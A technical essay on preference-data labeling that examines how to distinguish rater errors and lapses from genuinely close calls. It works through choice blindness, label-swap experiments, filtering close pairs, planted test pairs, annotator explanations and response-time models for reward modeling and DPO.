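These averages fit equally well whether every pair drew six to nine stray votes and none was close, or about a quarter of the pairs were toss-ups and nobody misclicked. Counting the votes on each pair would show which explanation is right. If even the most one-sided pairs had five dissenters, that would point to flips. Margins could also be computed from half of the raters and used to examine the other half's labels, so that the margins are independent of those labels.

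Even average disagreement rates limit how common label errors can be. If each rater independently flips a fraction ε of labels, two raters must disagree on at least 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs. An 11% disagreement rate therefore means a flip rate of at most about 6%, even if none of the pairs was close. The same raters disagreed on 16% of the pairs with directly written answers. Unless they were more careless with those pairs, something other than flips explains the difference.

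Agreement of 84% to 89% is much higher than the 63% in Anthropic's data. AI answers and forum posts differ in obvious ways, so the margins between them may have been wide. The raters may also have had similar tastes, since they were students at one university.

Some dissent in the study may also have come from raters mixing up two questions. On the same page, raters also chose which answer looked more human, and the majority picked different answers to the two questions on 44% to 57% of pairs. A rater who mixed them up would have been in the minority about half the time. Because these errors would be consistent, they would look like a firm difference in taste.

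Graded scores give another way to spot carelessness, because a close call should produce a small gap between two raters' scores, while a random answer can produce a large one. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had two people score each response to a set of Korean questions from 1 to 5. The two scores were within one point in 84% of cases and more than two points apart in 8%. Son and colleagues report that the large gaps often involved raters who gave several responses the same score after looking at them very briefly, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one response.

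Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the large gaps between raters' scores. If one score is random and the other careful, they differ by more than two points about 24% of the time when the careful scores are spread evenly over the scale, and 40% of the time when they are all 1s and 5s. Between a tenth and a fifth of all scores would have to be random to produce gaps that large in 8% of cases. That seems too many for raters who spent about two and a half minutes on an average response and had to justify each score. Some large gaps presumably arose because one rater caught an error that the other missed.

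### Is there a preference behind the label?

So far, we have assumed that raters change their answers because their impressions vary around an underlying preference. A rater may also change her answer because she has no preference at all, as mentioned in the first section.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold on to their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only the response they had picked. But four times per person, the page showed the other response, with a heading that said they had picked it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiment, published in 2005, people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces.

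Wu's participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a response that correctly mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star." After the swap, the participant praised the rival response as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet.

The 91% of swaps that passed without objection is neither an error rate nor a test–retest rate, because the original choices remained on record and nobody had to choose again. Some people also noticed swaps and kept quiet; nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

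| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this sorting, and people checked it. In the second row, participants seem to have remembered why they made their choice, even though the wrong response was on the screen. Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show someone defending a response they had rejected. Those cases are still a fifth of all swaps, and they suggest that a written justification is weak evidence of a real preference.

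If choice blindness mostly affects close pairs, it is fairly harmless, since someone who finds two responses equally good has little reason to notice a swap. Wu argues that weak preferences are more vulnerable, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, and the human results aren't broken down by margin. The evidence also rests on an odd definition, which counts a judge's preference as "strong" if it matches the HH-RLHF label and "weak" if it doesn't. A judge that correctly contradicts a misclick on an obvious pair would be counted as having a weak preference.

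Before any swaps, the participants' own choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, about seven percentage points below the 63% Anthropic found. Wu used only responses of up to 500 characters, and short responses may be harder to tell apart. At 56.1% agreement, a third of the labels would be minority labels even if all pairs had the same margin.

Ghafouri and colleagues make the broader case that some labels reflect no settled preference. They cite survey research from 1964 in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted these cases by apparent cause:

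- In 25 cases, they saw no plausible basis for a preference, as with the exchange of greetings mentioned earlier.
- In 14, the rater seemed to have built a judgement on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In four, the rater had apparently misunderstood or not read the response. One gave 47 points, and on another occasion 1 point, to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
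- In one, they saw a real but unsettled opinion.

These counts don't show how common missing preferences are, because all 44 cases were already inconsistent. The ratings are also of single responses, so a 33-point shift between sessions might not change which of two responses someone prefers, since the other response's score may shift too.

Ghafouri and colleagues offer two arguments against inattention as an alternative explanation for the inconsistencies. The first is that the inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This evidence is relevant because careless raters should be inconsistent on clear items too, whereas people without a settled view should waver mainly on close calls. But it is stronger evidence against habitual carelessness than against occasional lapses, which can happen on any item.

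Their second reply is that inconsistency depends on content and wording, whereas random lapses would not. The link with content is weaker than it seems, because the researchers used generic content, such as greetings, as one of the signs of a missing preference and then classified every inconsistency on such content as one. People may also pay less attention to greetings.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, also from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A single gap like that could be a lapse, but if most people's ratings shift in the same direction between two wordings, lapses can't be the reason, because they would push ratings both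 ways.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. But the scale may explain part of the difference in ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

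PluriHarms also allows a rough check of whether some disagreement remains even on clear pairs. For four pairs of similar prompts, the researchers judged from the content that one was more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), a rater scored the prompt judged milder more than 15 points higher. That rate is not far from the 6% limit for the 100 university raters or the 5% flip rate estimated for the crystal experts. Some of the 31 cases may be honest disagreement about what counts as harmful, so the share of careless answers could well be lower.

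## What errors and close pairs each do to a trained model

A developer needs to tell errors from close calls only if the two affect the trained model differently, and in theory they do. On the boiling-point pair, which has a margin of 6, one label for 50 °C pulls the margin down as strongly as about 400 labels for 100 °C push it up. On the sky pair, which has a margin of 0.2, about 1.2 labels for the better explanation balance one label for the other.

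The table shows the margin that a network would learn from many labels after someone swaps a share of them at random.

| True margin | Learned margin, 10% swapped | Learned margin, 30% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.84 |

Swapping 10% of the labels reduces the boiling-point pair's margin by almost 4 and the sky pair's by only 0.04. The better response still scores higher in every row, because random swaps below 50% shrink margins without reversing them. With few labels, chance can easily reverse the order of a close pair, but picking the wrong one of two nearly equal responses does little harm. Errors on clear pairs should therefore mainly shrink margins, and a test that only counts correctly ordered pairs should fail to detect most of the damage.

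### Random swaps in HH-RLHF

Wu ran this test in the same paper as the choice-blindness study. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on those pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50% it fell to chance, 17.4 points below the model trained on the original labels. The average margin between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimates that the margin halves at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

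The formula predicts a similar result. If margins follow the bell curve from earlier sections and a network learns the recorded probabilities exactly, its average margin halves at a swap rate of about 20%. Such a network would always lose half its margin by the time the swap rate reached 25%, so Gemma's figure is too high to match it. But Wu trained no models between 30% and 50%, so the fitted curve is only approximate in that range.

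Noisier labels should produce smaller margins, so a halved margin isn't necessarily a fault. At 50% swaps, confident correct predictions had dropped from 39% of the test pairs to almost none, but confident wrong predictions had not increased.

Swapping labels changed the rankings more than it changed the accuracy. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. This nearly even split suggests most of these pairs were close. Two models trained on different samples of clean labels would presumably disagree on some of them too.

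Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Picking raised quality by an average of 0.335 when the model was trained on the original labels, and by about zero when 50% of the labels were swapped. The model trained on the original labels had an advantage because its scores were also used to measure quality.

The correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. At 50%, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), although the labels then contained no information about length. That tendency must come from the network's starting weights or the training procedure.

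### Swaps aimed at easy or hard pairs

Wu also swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs should do far more harm. The middle column of the table gives the share of labels that would still favour the better response, calculated from the same bell curve. The last column gives the share of test pairs that Wu's DeBERTa models ordered differently from the clean model.

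| Labels swapped | Labels for the better response, expected | Test pairs ordered differently, reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | – |
| 30% at random | 59% | 20% |
| 30% with the lowest margins | 68% | 40% |
| 30% with the highest margins | 49% | 23% |
| 50% at random | 50% | 44% |

Contrary to expectation, swaps on the hard pairs reportedly came close to destroying what both networks learned, while swaps on the easy pairs left it largely intact.

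Wu suggests that close calls contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This holds for correct labels late in training, because a network that already scores 100 °C higher by a margin of 6 learns almost nothing from one more label for it. Swapped labels are an exception, since they change the network most when the pair is clear.

The paper doesn't explain how Wu computed the margins used to rank the pairs. If a low margin means the two responses' rewards are close, whichever is higher, the hard pairs are close calls, and reversing their labels should do little harm. If the margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the reward model scores the rejected response higher in many of the hard pairs. Reversing those labels should raise accuracy, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

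Neither reading predicts the reported damage. The numbers would make sense if the two groups had been accidentally swapped, though nothing in the paper shows that they were. Until someone repeats the experiment, its result is weak evidence that errors on close pairs do more harm.

### Ambiguous labels or coin tosses?

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation that seems to show that ambiguous pairs are harmful. The researchers trained small networks on 16,384 artificial comparisons. They replaced the true choice probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10% to 80% of these comparisons. They measured regret, the reward lost by following the network's choice instead of the truly better option. Regret rose with the share of replaced probabilities, and the researchers take this as support for filtering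 out ambiguous pairs.

But the true rewards stayed the same, so a pair with a margin of 3 could receive a label that was nearly random, which is a lapse rather than a close call. On average, replacing 80% of the probabilities has the same effect as flipping 40% of the labels. The simulation therefore shows that careless answers do harm, but it doesn't test pairs that are actually close.

Their theory does deal with real closeness. If e is the squared error in the learned rewards, regret is at most a constant times

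e^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best response rarely wins narrowly. Suppose e is 0.001. Leaving out the constant, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0, about 0.03 at α = 0.5 and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. When the best response has a clear lead, even rough estimates of the rewards identify it.

But this doesn't justify deleting close pairs from the training set. The condition is about the choices the developer will use the model for, and deleting those pairs doesn't make these choices clearer.

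### Training on natural labels

Gooding and Mansoor compared natural labels, using the Reddit summaries from the previous section. They drew four sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

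They also compared the models' rewards with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Consistency means factual agreement with the source.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
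| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise the spread set's high scores for coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge automatically. But that set scored poorly on consistency, and the random sample had the highest average across the four columns (0.63, against 0.57 for both the spread and high-agreement sets). A developer who worries most about factual errors would choose the high-agreement pairs.

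Among small summarisers trained with these reward models, the one based on the spread set again scored best on word overlap with reference summaries. The high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three overlap measures. Low-agreement pairs make poor training data on their own, but some seem to help in a mixture. The low-agreement set may also contain lapses and differences in taste, so its poor results may not be due to closeness alone.

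*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering the human-labeled pairs in HH-RLHF. The researchers trained a first reward model, sorted the pairs by the size of the difference between the two responses' rewards, and kept the top pairs in subsets ranging from 40% to 90% of the data. For comparison, they drew random subsets of the same sizes. They then trained new reward models on the subsets and used them for reinforcement learning.

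GPT-4 compared the resulting language models' answers with the responses that human raters had chosen. The table gives the best win rate for each kind of subset and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept. The last row is for DPO.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
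| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

In the reinforcement learning experiments, training on the filtered pairs also beat training on a random subset of the same size in nearly every comparison. This is the best evidence here for dropping close pairs, but it isn't evidence about errors, because the filter ignores the sign of the reward difference. If a rater preferred "That's a tough one." to a paragraph of study tips, the filter would keep that label because the two rewards are far apart.

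Win rates declined again when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the data. They think the reward model learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs. When they instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, accuracy fell below 50%. This may be a side effect of the sorting, because a pair's difference can end up near zero when its label conflicts with what the network learned from other pairs.

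The researchers report that filtering improves "calibrated accuracy", but actual accuracy was about the same as with random subsets. Their measure is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, which rises when a model becomes overconfident. For example, a model that is right on 70% of pairs scores 58% if it is well calibrated and 70% confident every time, but 70% if it is always certain. The reported improvement is therefore not evidence of better calibration, and may even indicate worse calibration.

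### Equal numbers of clear and close pairs

Several recent experiments compare clear and close pairs, but they use ratings from language models. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group separately. Groups with larger differences gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model.

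*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the clearest pairs gave the worst results. The researchers scored responses from 0 to 9 and built training sets of similar size from pairs with different score gaps. Models trained on pairs 2 or 3 points apart did best, with a benchmark average 1.29 points higher than models trained on pairs one point apart and 5.42 points higher than models trained on pairs at least four points apart.

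Response quality may explain much of this conflict. A pair with a very large score difference usually contains a bad response, and a model that rarely writes such responses learns little from avoiding them. He and colleagues kept the mix of score differences the same and found that training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When they introduced their recommendations one at a time, requiring a moderate difference added only 0.45 points. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also reports better results from selecting a third of the data by both quality and score difference than from selecting a third by difference alone.

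Training on close pairs usually improves a model less than training on pairs further apart, but it doesn't necessarily make the model worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained one model on pairs in which one response's reward was two standard deviations above average and the other's was one. That model had a win rate of 34.6%, well below those of models trained on pairs further apart, but no set of pairs left a model worse than it started.

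DPO has a particular problem with similar responses. Its loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, so training can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected one's falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. To avoid it, Pang and colleagues suggest using DPO only on clear pairs, then training the model to imitate the chosen response in close ones.

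With Llama 3 8B, this method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. It lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%, although the paper describes the method as consistently better. Treating more pairs as close also shrank the gain on AlpacaEval 2. When the cut-off assigned about half the data to imitation, the length-corrected win rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

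These results don't show that the *preferences* on close pairs were useful. Imitation training doesn't use the rejected response, so the improvement may come just from training on more decent answers. Training on the rejected responses from the same pairs would be a good check, since they were nearly as good as the chosen ones.

Ratings from language models also leave out the randomness of human choices. There are no minority labels to limit the margin, so DPO treats a narrow win the same as a wide one, as with the automatic scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

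### Should developers drop close pairs?

Some developers drop close pairs because they expect the labels to be noisy. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) kept only samples on which all annotators agreed and required the two ratings in a pair to differ by at least 5 points. It tested several thresholds and chose this one to balance noise and nuance.

Cost and memorisation, both discussed earlier, are better reasons to drop close pairs than the belief that their labels are wrong. A developer who has a fixed budget and only wants a model to pick the better response often does better by buying clearer pairs.

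The case for keeping close pairs is strongest when the size of the margin matters, as it does in reinforcement learning. Labels on a close pair are good evidence of how much better one response is, even though they are poor evidence of which one is better. With 100 labels, a developer can estimate the sky pair's margin to within about 0.4 in either direction. On the boiling-point pair, there is a 78% chance that none of 100 careful raters picks 50 °C. If none does, the labels show only that the margin is large.

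Filtering by agreement can also distort the margins of the pairs that remain. Suppose three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. Among those, the odds in favour of the better response are the original odds cubed, so every margin triples. A 73% preference becomes 95%, and the sky pair's 55% becomes 65%. If the developer instead selects pairs by a margin estimated from other raters' labels, the remaining labels keep their original odds.

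None of the experiments in this section measured whether predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time. Wu measured accuracy and margins, Gooding and Mansoor measured accuracy and summary quality, and most of the others measured win rates. These experiments could therefore have missed the main benefit of keeping close pairs. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, where a model trained only on clear pairs was nearly certain about ties.

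Dropping close pairs also changes which prompts remain. He and colleagues found that the best prompts for training were those where different language models' responses received similar scores. They suggest that such prompts force a model to learn subtle distinctions instead of obvious mistakes. A strict filter on score differences would remove many pairs from these prompts.

Two responses can be close because they are almost identical, or because each is better in a different way. For example, one explanation may be more accurate and the other easier for a ten-year-old to follow. A label on that pair helps show how raters weigh accuracy against simplicity, while a label on two near-copies shows very little and can cause likelihood displacement in DPO. The experiments above sorted pairs by scores or agreement, so they don't show how much of the harm from close pairs is due to near-copies.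 A developer could compare the texts before paying for labels, remove the near-copies, and keep the close pairs whose responses differ in substance.

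## Extra measurements that tell errors from close calls

Recorded choices rarely show why a rater disagreed, so a developer who wants to know has to collect more data. The table lists four extra measurements and the result to expect from each, depending on what caused the suspicious label.

| Cause | Other raters | Same rater, asked again | After reading other raters' reasons | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
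| Flip or lapse | Nearly all choose the other response | Usually changes her answer | Withdraws the label | Ordinary for a misclick, often odd for a lapse |
| Close call | Split | Changes her answer about half the time | Finds both sides' reasons sensible | Long |
| Different tastes | Split | Repeats her answer | Keeps her preference | Short |
| Missed fact | Often miss it too | Often repeats her answer | Withdraws the label | Long, if little else separates the responses |

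In every column, two of the causes look similar. For instance, close calls and differences in taste both split the raters, and a rater may withdraw a label because she misclicked or because someone pointed out a fact she had missed. A developer therefore needs at least two of these measurements.

### More votes, and second answers

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an even pair, on which raters choose each response half the time, from a pair that splits them 80/20. Five votes are too few, because a 4–1 split occurs on 31% of even pairs and 42% of 80/20 pairs, so it is weak evidence either way. The table shows how large a majority is needed to keep false alarms at about 5% or less.

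| Votes | Majority required | Even pairs that reach it | 80/20 pairs that reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 2% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 4% | 80% |
| 30 | 21 | 4% | 94% |

Twenty votes per pair are enough for most purposes, but collecting them for all 170,000 pairs in HH-RLHF would take 3.4 million labels, so a developer can afford that many votes only for a sample. Public datasets offer far fewer votes per pair. MultiPref has four, and with four votes, a pair whose two responses are equally likely to be preferred still has a one-in-eight chance of a unanimous result.

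Even 20 votes don't show why a pair splits 80/20. All raters may share a margin of 1.39, or about four in five may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. As on the necklace pair, asking raters a second time can help distinguish these cases, because 32% change their answer if they share a margin but only 9% do if they have firm tastes. About 22 raters answering twice would usually be enough.

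Second answers don't separate flips from close calls, though. If a pair has an obvious winner but raters flip 20% of their labels, 32% of raters still change their answer the second time. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of the flip rate. If it is 5%, an obvious pair draws four or more dissenters among 20 raters only 2% of the time, whereas an 80/20 pair does so 59% of the time. Four dissenters are then good evidence that the pair isn't an obvious one with a few slips.

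Raters can also remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Rewording the request partly avoids this, but the new wording may change a rater's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency in the typical rater, not just in a few unreliable ones, so a developer should collect second answers from every rater.

### Planted pairs

The simplest way to measure the flip rate is to plant pairs with an obvious winner among the real ones. On the boiling-point pair, careful raters choose wrongly only 0.25% of the time, so the share of wrong answers is almost exactly the flip rate.

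Measuring a 5% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 answers, which is practical for a group of raters but not for each person. A rater who flips 5% of her labels has a 36% chance of labeling all 20 planted pairs correctly, compared with 1% for a rater who flips 20%. Planted pairs can therefore expose very careless raters and give an average error rate for the rest.

That average already helps to interpret a low agreement rate. If two raters each flip a share ε of their labels independently, the agreement rate without flips would be

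½ + (observed rate − ½) / (1 − 2ε)².

For Anthropic's 63%, this gives 66% if the assumed flip rate is 5% and 70% if it is 10%. Flips at these rates would leave most of the disagreement unexplained, and the developer would learn this without identifying any flipped labels.

Published figures rarely allow this calculation. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the share of judgements it excluded, but that share isn't a lapse rate because the paper doesn't count failed attention checks separately.

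Raters may recognise planted pairs and pay more attention to them. Also, a rater who never misjudges two short answers about boiling water may still skim two long ones about tax law. Planted pairs should therefore match the real ones in length and style.

Test pairs with a known better response reveal missed facts only if someone hides an error in them. A developer could take a correct solution to a compound-interest problem, remove one year from the calculation, and pair the altered version with the original. If raters fail 5% of the obvious pairs but 40% of the altered ones, most of the failures on the altered pairs are missed facts. Altered pairs take more work to write, and their failure rate applies only to the kinds of error that the developer thought to hide.

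### Reasons, and a second look at them

It is more expensive to ask raters for their reasons and then have them judge those reasons later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, did this with sentences instead of preferences. Annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The researchers chose 500 items on which people had disagreed, and four annotators labelled them. The annotators could choose several labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total.

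At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still approved of their own explanation.

One item contains a clear annotation mistake. The premise was that "they" made little effort to convert the local inhabitants of Asia, and the hypothesis was that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators marked the hypothesis as false, but one also marked it as true, with an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand", which has nothing to do with either sentence. All four later rejected that explanation, including the annotator who wrote it.

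In another item, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the hypothesis false because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. The annotator later rejected that reason, presumably after reading a colleague's point that the premise doesn't give a highest price. Two of the other three annotators still thought the reason made sense. The label is an error by the researchers' definition, but it could also be a defensible reading that the annotator gave up.

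Overall, the annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations. Of 878 different labels on the 500 items, 129 (14.7%) turned out to be errors. The average number of labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. If every item kept at least one label, about a third of the extra labels were errors and two thirds were valid alternatives. (The paper also says that 188 items were "self-identified as errors". Since there are only 129 erroneous labels, this presumably counts items with at least one rejected explanation.)

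The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision summarises the whole ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Ranking method | Errors among the top 100 | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 15 | 14.7% |
| Classifier using a network's training record and some known errors | 18 | 17.7% |
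| Average probability a network gave the label during training | 24 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 | 31.3% |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 35 | 32.5% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 42 | 40.8% |
| Approval by the other annotators | 47 | 46.5% |

The average probability during training resembles the preference strength that Wang and colleagues computed for HH-RLHF, because both methods flag labels that disagree with a trained network's predictions. On its own, it did only slightly better than chance here. But when Weber-Genzel and colleagues used it to break ties between labels with equal numbers of votes from the four annotators, average precision rose to 50.4%, the best result of all.

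Even the best ranking in the table put more valid labels than errors in its top 100. GPT-4 raised 54 false alarms, at least 43 of which were on items with several valid answers. Its main weakness was therefore in telling mistakes from reasonable minority views.

This comparison unfairly favors the four annotators' votes. A label that three people chose counts as an error only if all three later reject their reasons, so popular labels are less likely to be errors by definition. The result therefore doesn't show that four experts generally find errors better than 100 crowdworkers do.

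The method should also work for preferences, with some changes. If one rater writes that a solution leaves out a year, the others can check this and withdraw their labels. On the sky pair, raters might accept both "easier for a child" and "more accurate" as good reasons. This would show that neither choice was a mistake, but not whether the raters have lasting tastes or find the responses about equal. Wu's choice-blindness experiment also showed that people defend choices they never made, so a rater's approval of their own explanation is weak evidence of a real preference.

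The main obstacle is annotator time. The four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the labels and explanations and 15 on the review, a combined 20 minutes per item. At that rate, annotating HH-RLHF would take more than 55,000 hours.

### Errors defined by contradictory grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) draws a similar distinction for reward models with much less effort. Each response gets a grade of good, normal or bad in addition to the preference label. If the chosen response has a lower grade than the rejected one, the paper calls this a logical inconsistency, and the pair is removed. If one annotator grades a pair good and normal while another grades it good and bad, the paper calls this subjective ambiguity, and the pair is kept because both annotators prefer the same response.

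The paper reports that fewer than 0.1% of samples are logically inconsistent. This figure mostly shows that automatic scores seldom contradict each other, and it doesn't measure how often people misclick. In the general-domain data, the grades came from GPT-4o, with manual corrections where a mathematics or coding answer could be checked. Part of the preference data came from UltraFeedback, which language models had also labelled.

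The three grades also miss many errors. If both explanations of the sky are good, for example, a flipped label produces no contradiction. The definition of ambiguity also leaves out the most important kind of disagreement, where two raters prefer opposite responses. In VariErr, by contrast, annotators could disagree completely and both be right.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. A drift-diffusion model describes this as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each response. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the evidence drifts at a rate equal to the margin Δ and the boundaries lie at −½ and ½. The chance of choosing the better response is then σ(Δ), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the mean decision time is

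tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ).

| Margin Δ | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean decision time, compared with a tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Response times hardly differ among close pairs, but among clear pairs they keep falling as the margin grows, even though nearly everyone already makes the same choice. If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals 2Δ, so in theory a developer can calculate the margin from the two averages if the raters share the same rewards. The time model will never be exactly right, so *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training loss designed to keep small errors in that model from biasing the learned rewards.

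In the bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, people's mean response time over 31,854 choices fell from 2.2 seconds on exact ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. With the slope that Xing fitted to the pooled choices, the formula predicts that a decision at the largest gap takes 55% as long as a decision on a tie. The recorded times match this prediction if people spend about 0.4 seconds of each response seeing the bars and pressing a key, which is plausible.

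A single response time is still weak evidence of the gap's size. Xing calculates that it carried 0.035 bits of information about the size, compared with 0.0001 bits for the label. If all seven gaps from −3 to 3 were equally common, identifying the size would take almost 2 bits. Eye movements were also informative. An extra second of looking at one bar rather than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step difference in the real gap. This doesn't prove that looking changed people's choices, because they may look longer at a bar they are already leaning towards.

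Response times are much harder to use when people compare texts, because they spend most of the time reading. If reading times varied by about 30 seconds from one label to the next and the difference between close and clear pairs stayed at 0.8 seconds, detecting that difference would take about 22,000 labels in each group. The difference may well be larger for text, and a developer can adjust for length, but raw times would mostly reflect how long the responses were and how fast each person reads.

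Response times should be better at detecting haste. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater who decides on a tenth of the usual evidence chooses the better response only 55% of the time on a pair with a margin of 2. A careful rater has the same accuracy on the sky pair but takes about 100 times as long. When raters split evenly, very short times suggest carelessness and long times suggest a close call.

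Xing argues that response times could separate near-ties from large differences that raters fail to resolve. The experiment doesn't test this, because both bars were clearly visible. If the missing year doesn't affect a rater's impression of the compound-interest solutions, the drift-diffusion model predicts the same choices and response times as for a pair that is truly close.

*ResponseRank* offers a practical way to use such imperfect times. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger margins. Because it compares times only within one rater, a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences. For a single comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In simulations, the method matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. The researchers confirmed by shuffling the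 times that the gain came from the times themselves.

However, the simulated times followed the inverse relationship that the method relies on, and the test with language model responses used annotator agreement instead of times. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes and could release the data. With these records and repeated labels on the same pairs, researchers could measure how much decision times help tell errors from close calls in text comparisons.

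### Sorting pairs by the model's own margin

The cheapest option requires no new data from raters. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) uses the language model's own DPO margin to divide each label's influence among a clean, a flip and a tie state. Training follows the label in the clean state, follows the opposite label in the flip state, and pulls the margin towards zero in the tie state.

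The method first subtracts the recent average margin from the pair's margin and divides by the recent standard deviation. The result, z, is positive if the model agrees with the label more strongly than it does on average. Each state then gets a score:

clean: log w₁ + z/τ

flip: log w₂ − z/τ

tie: log w₃ − |z|/τ′

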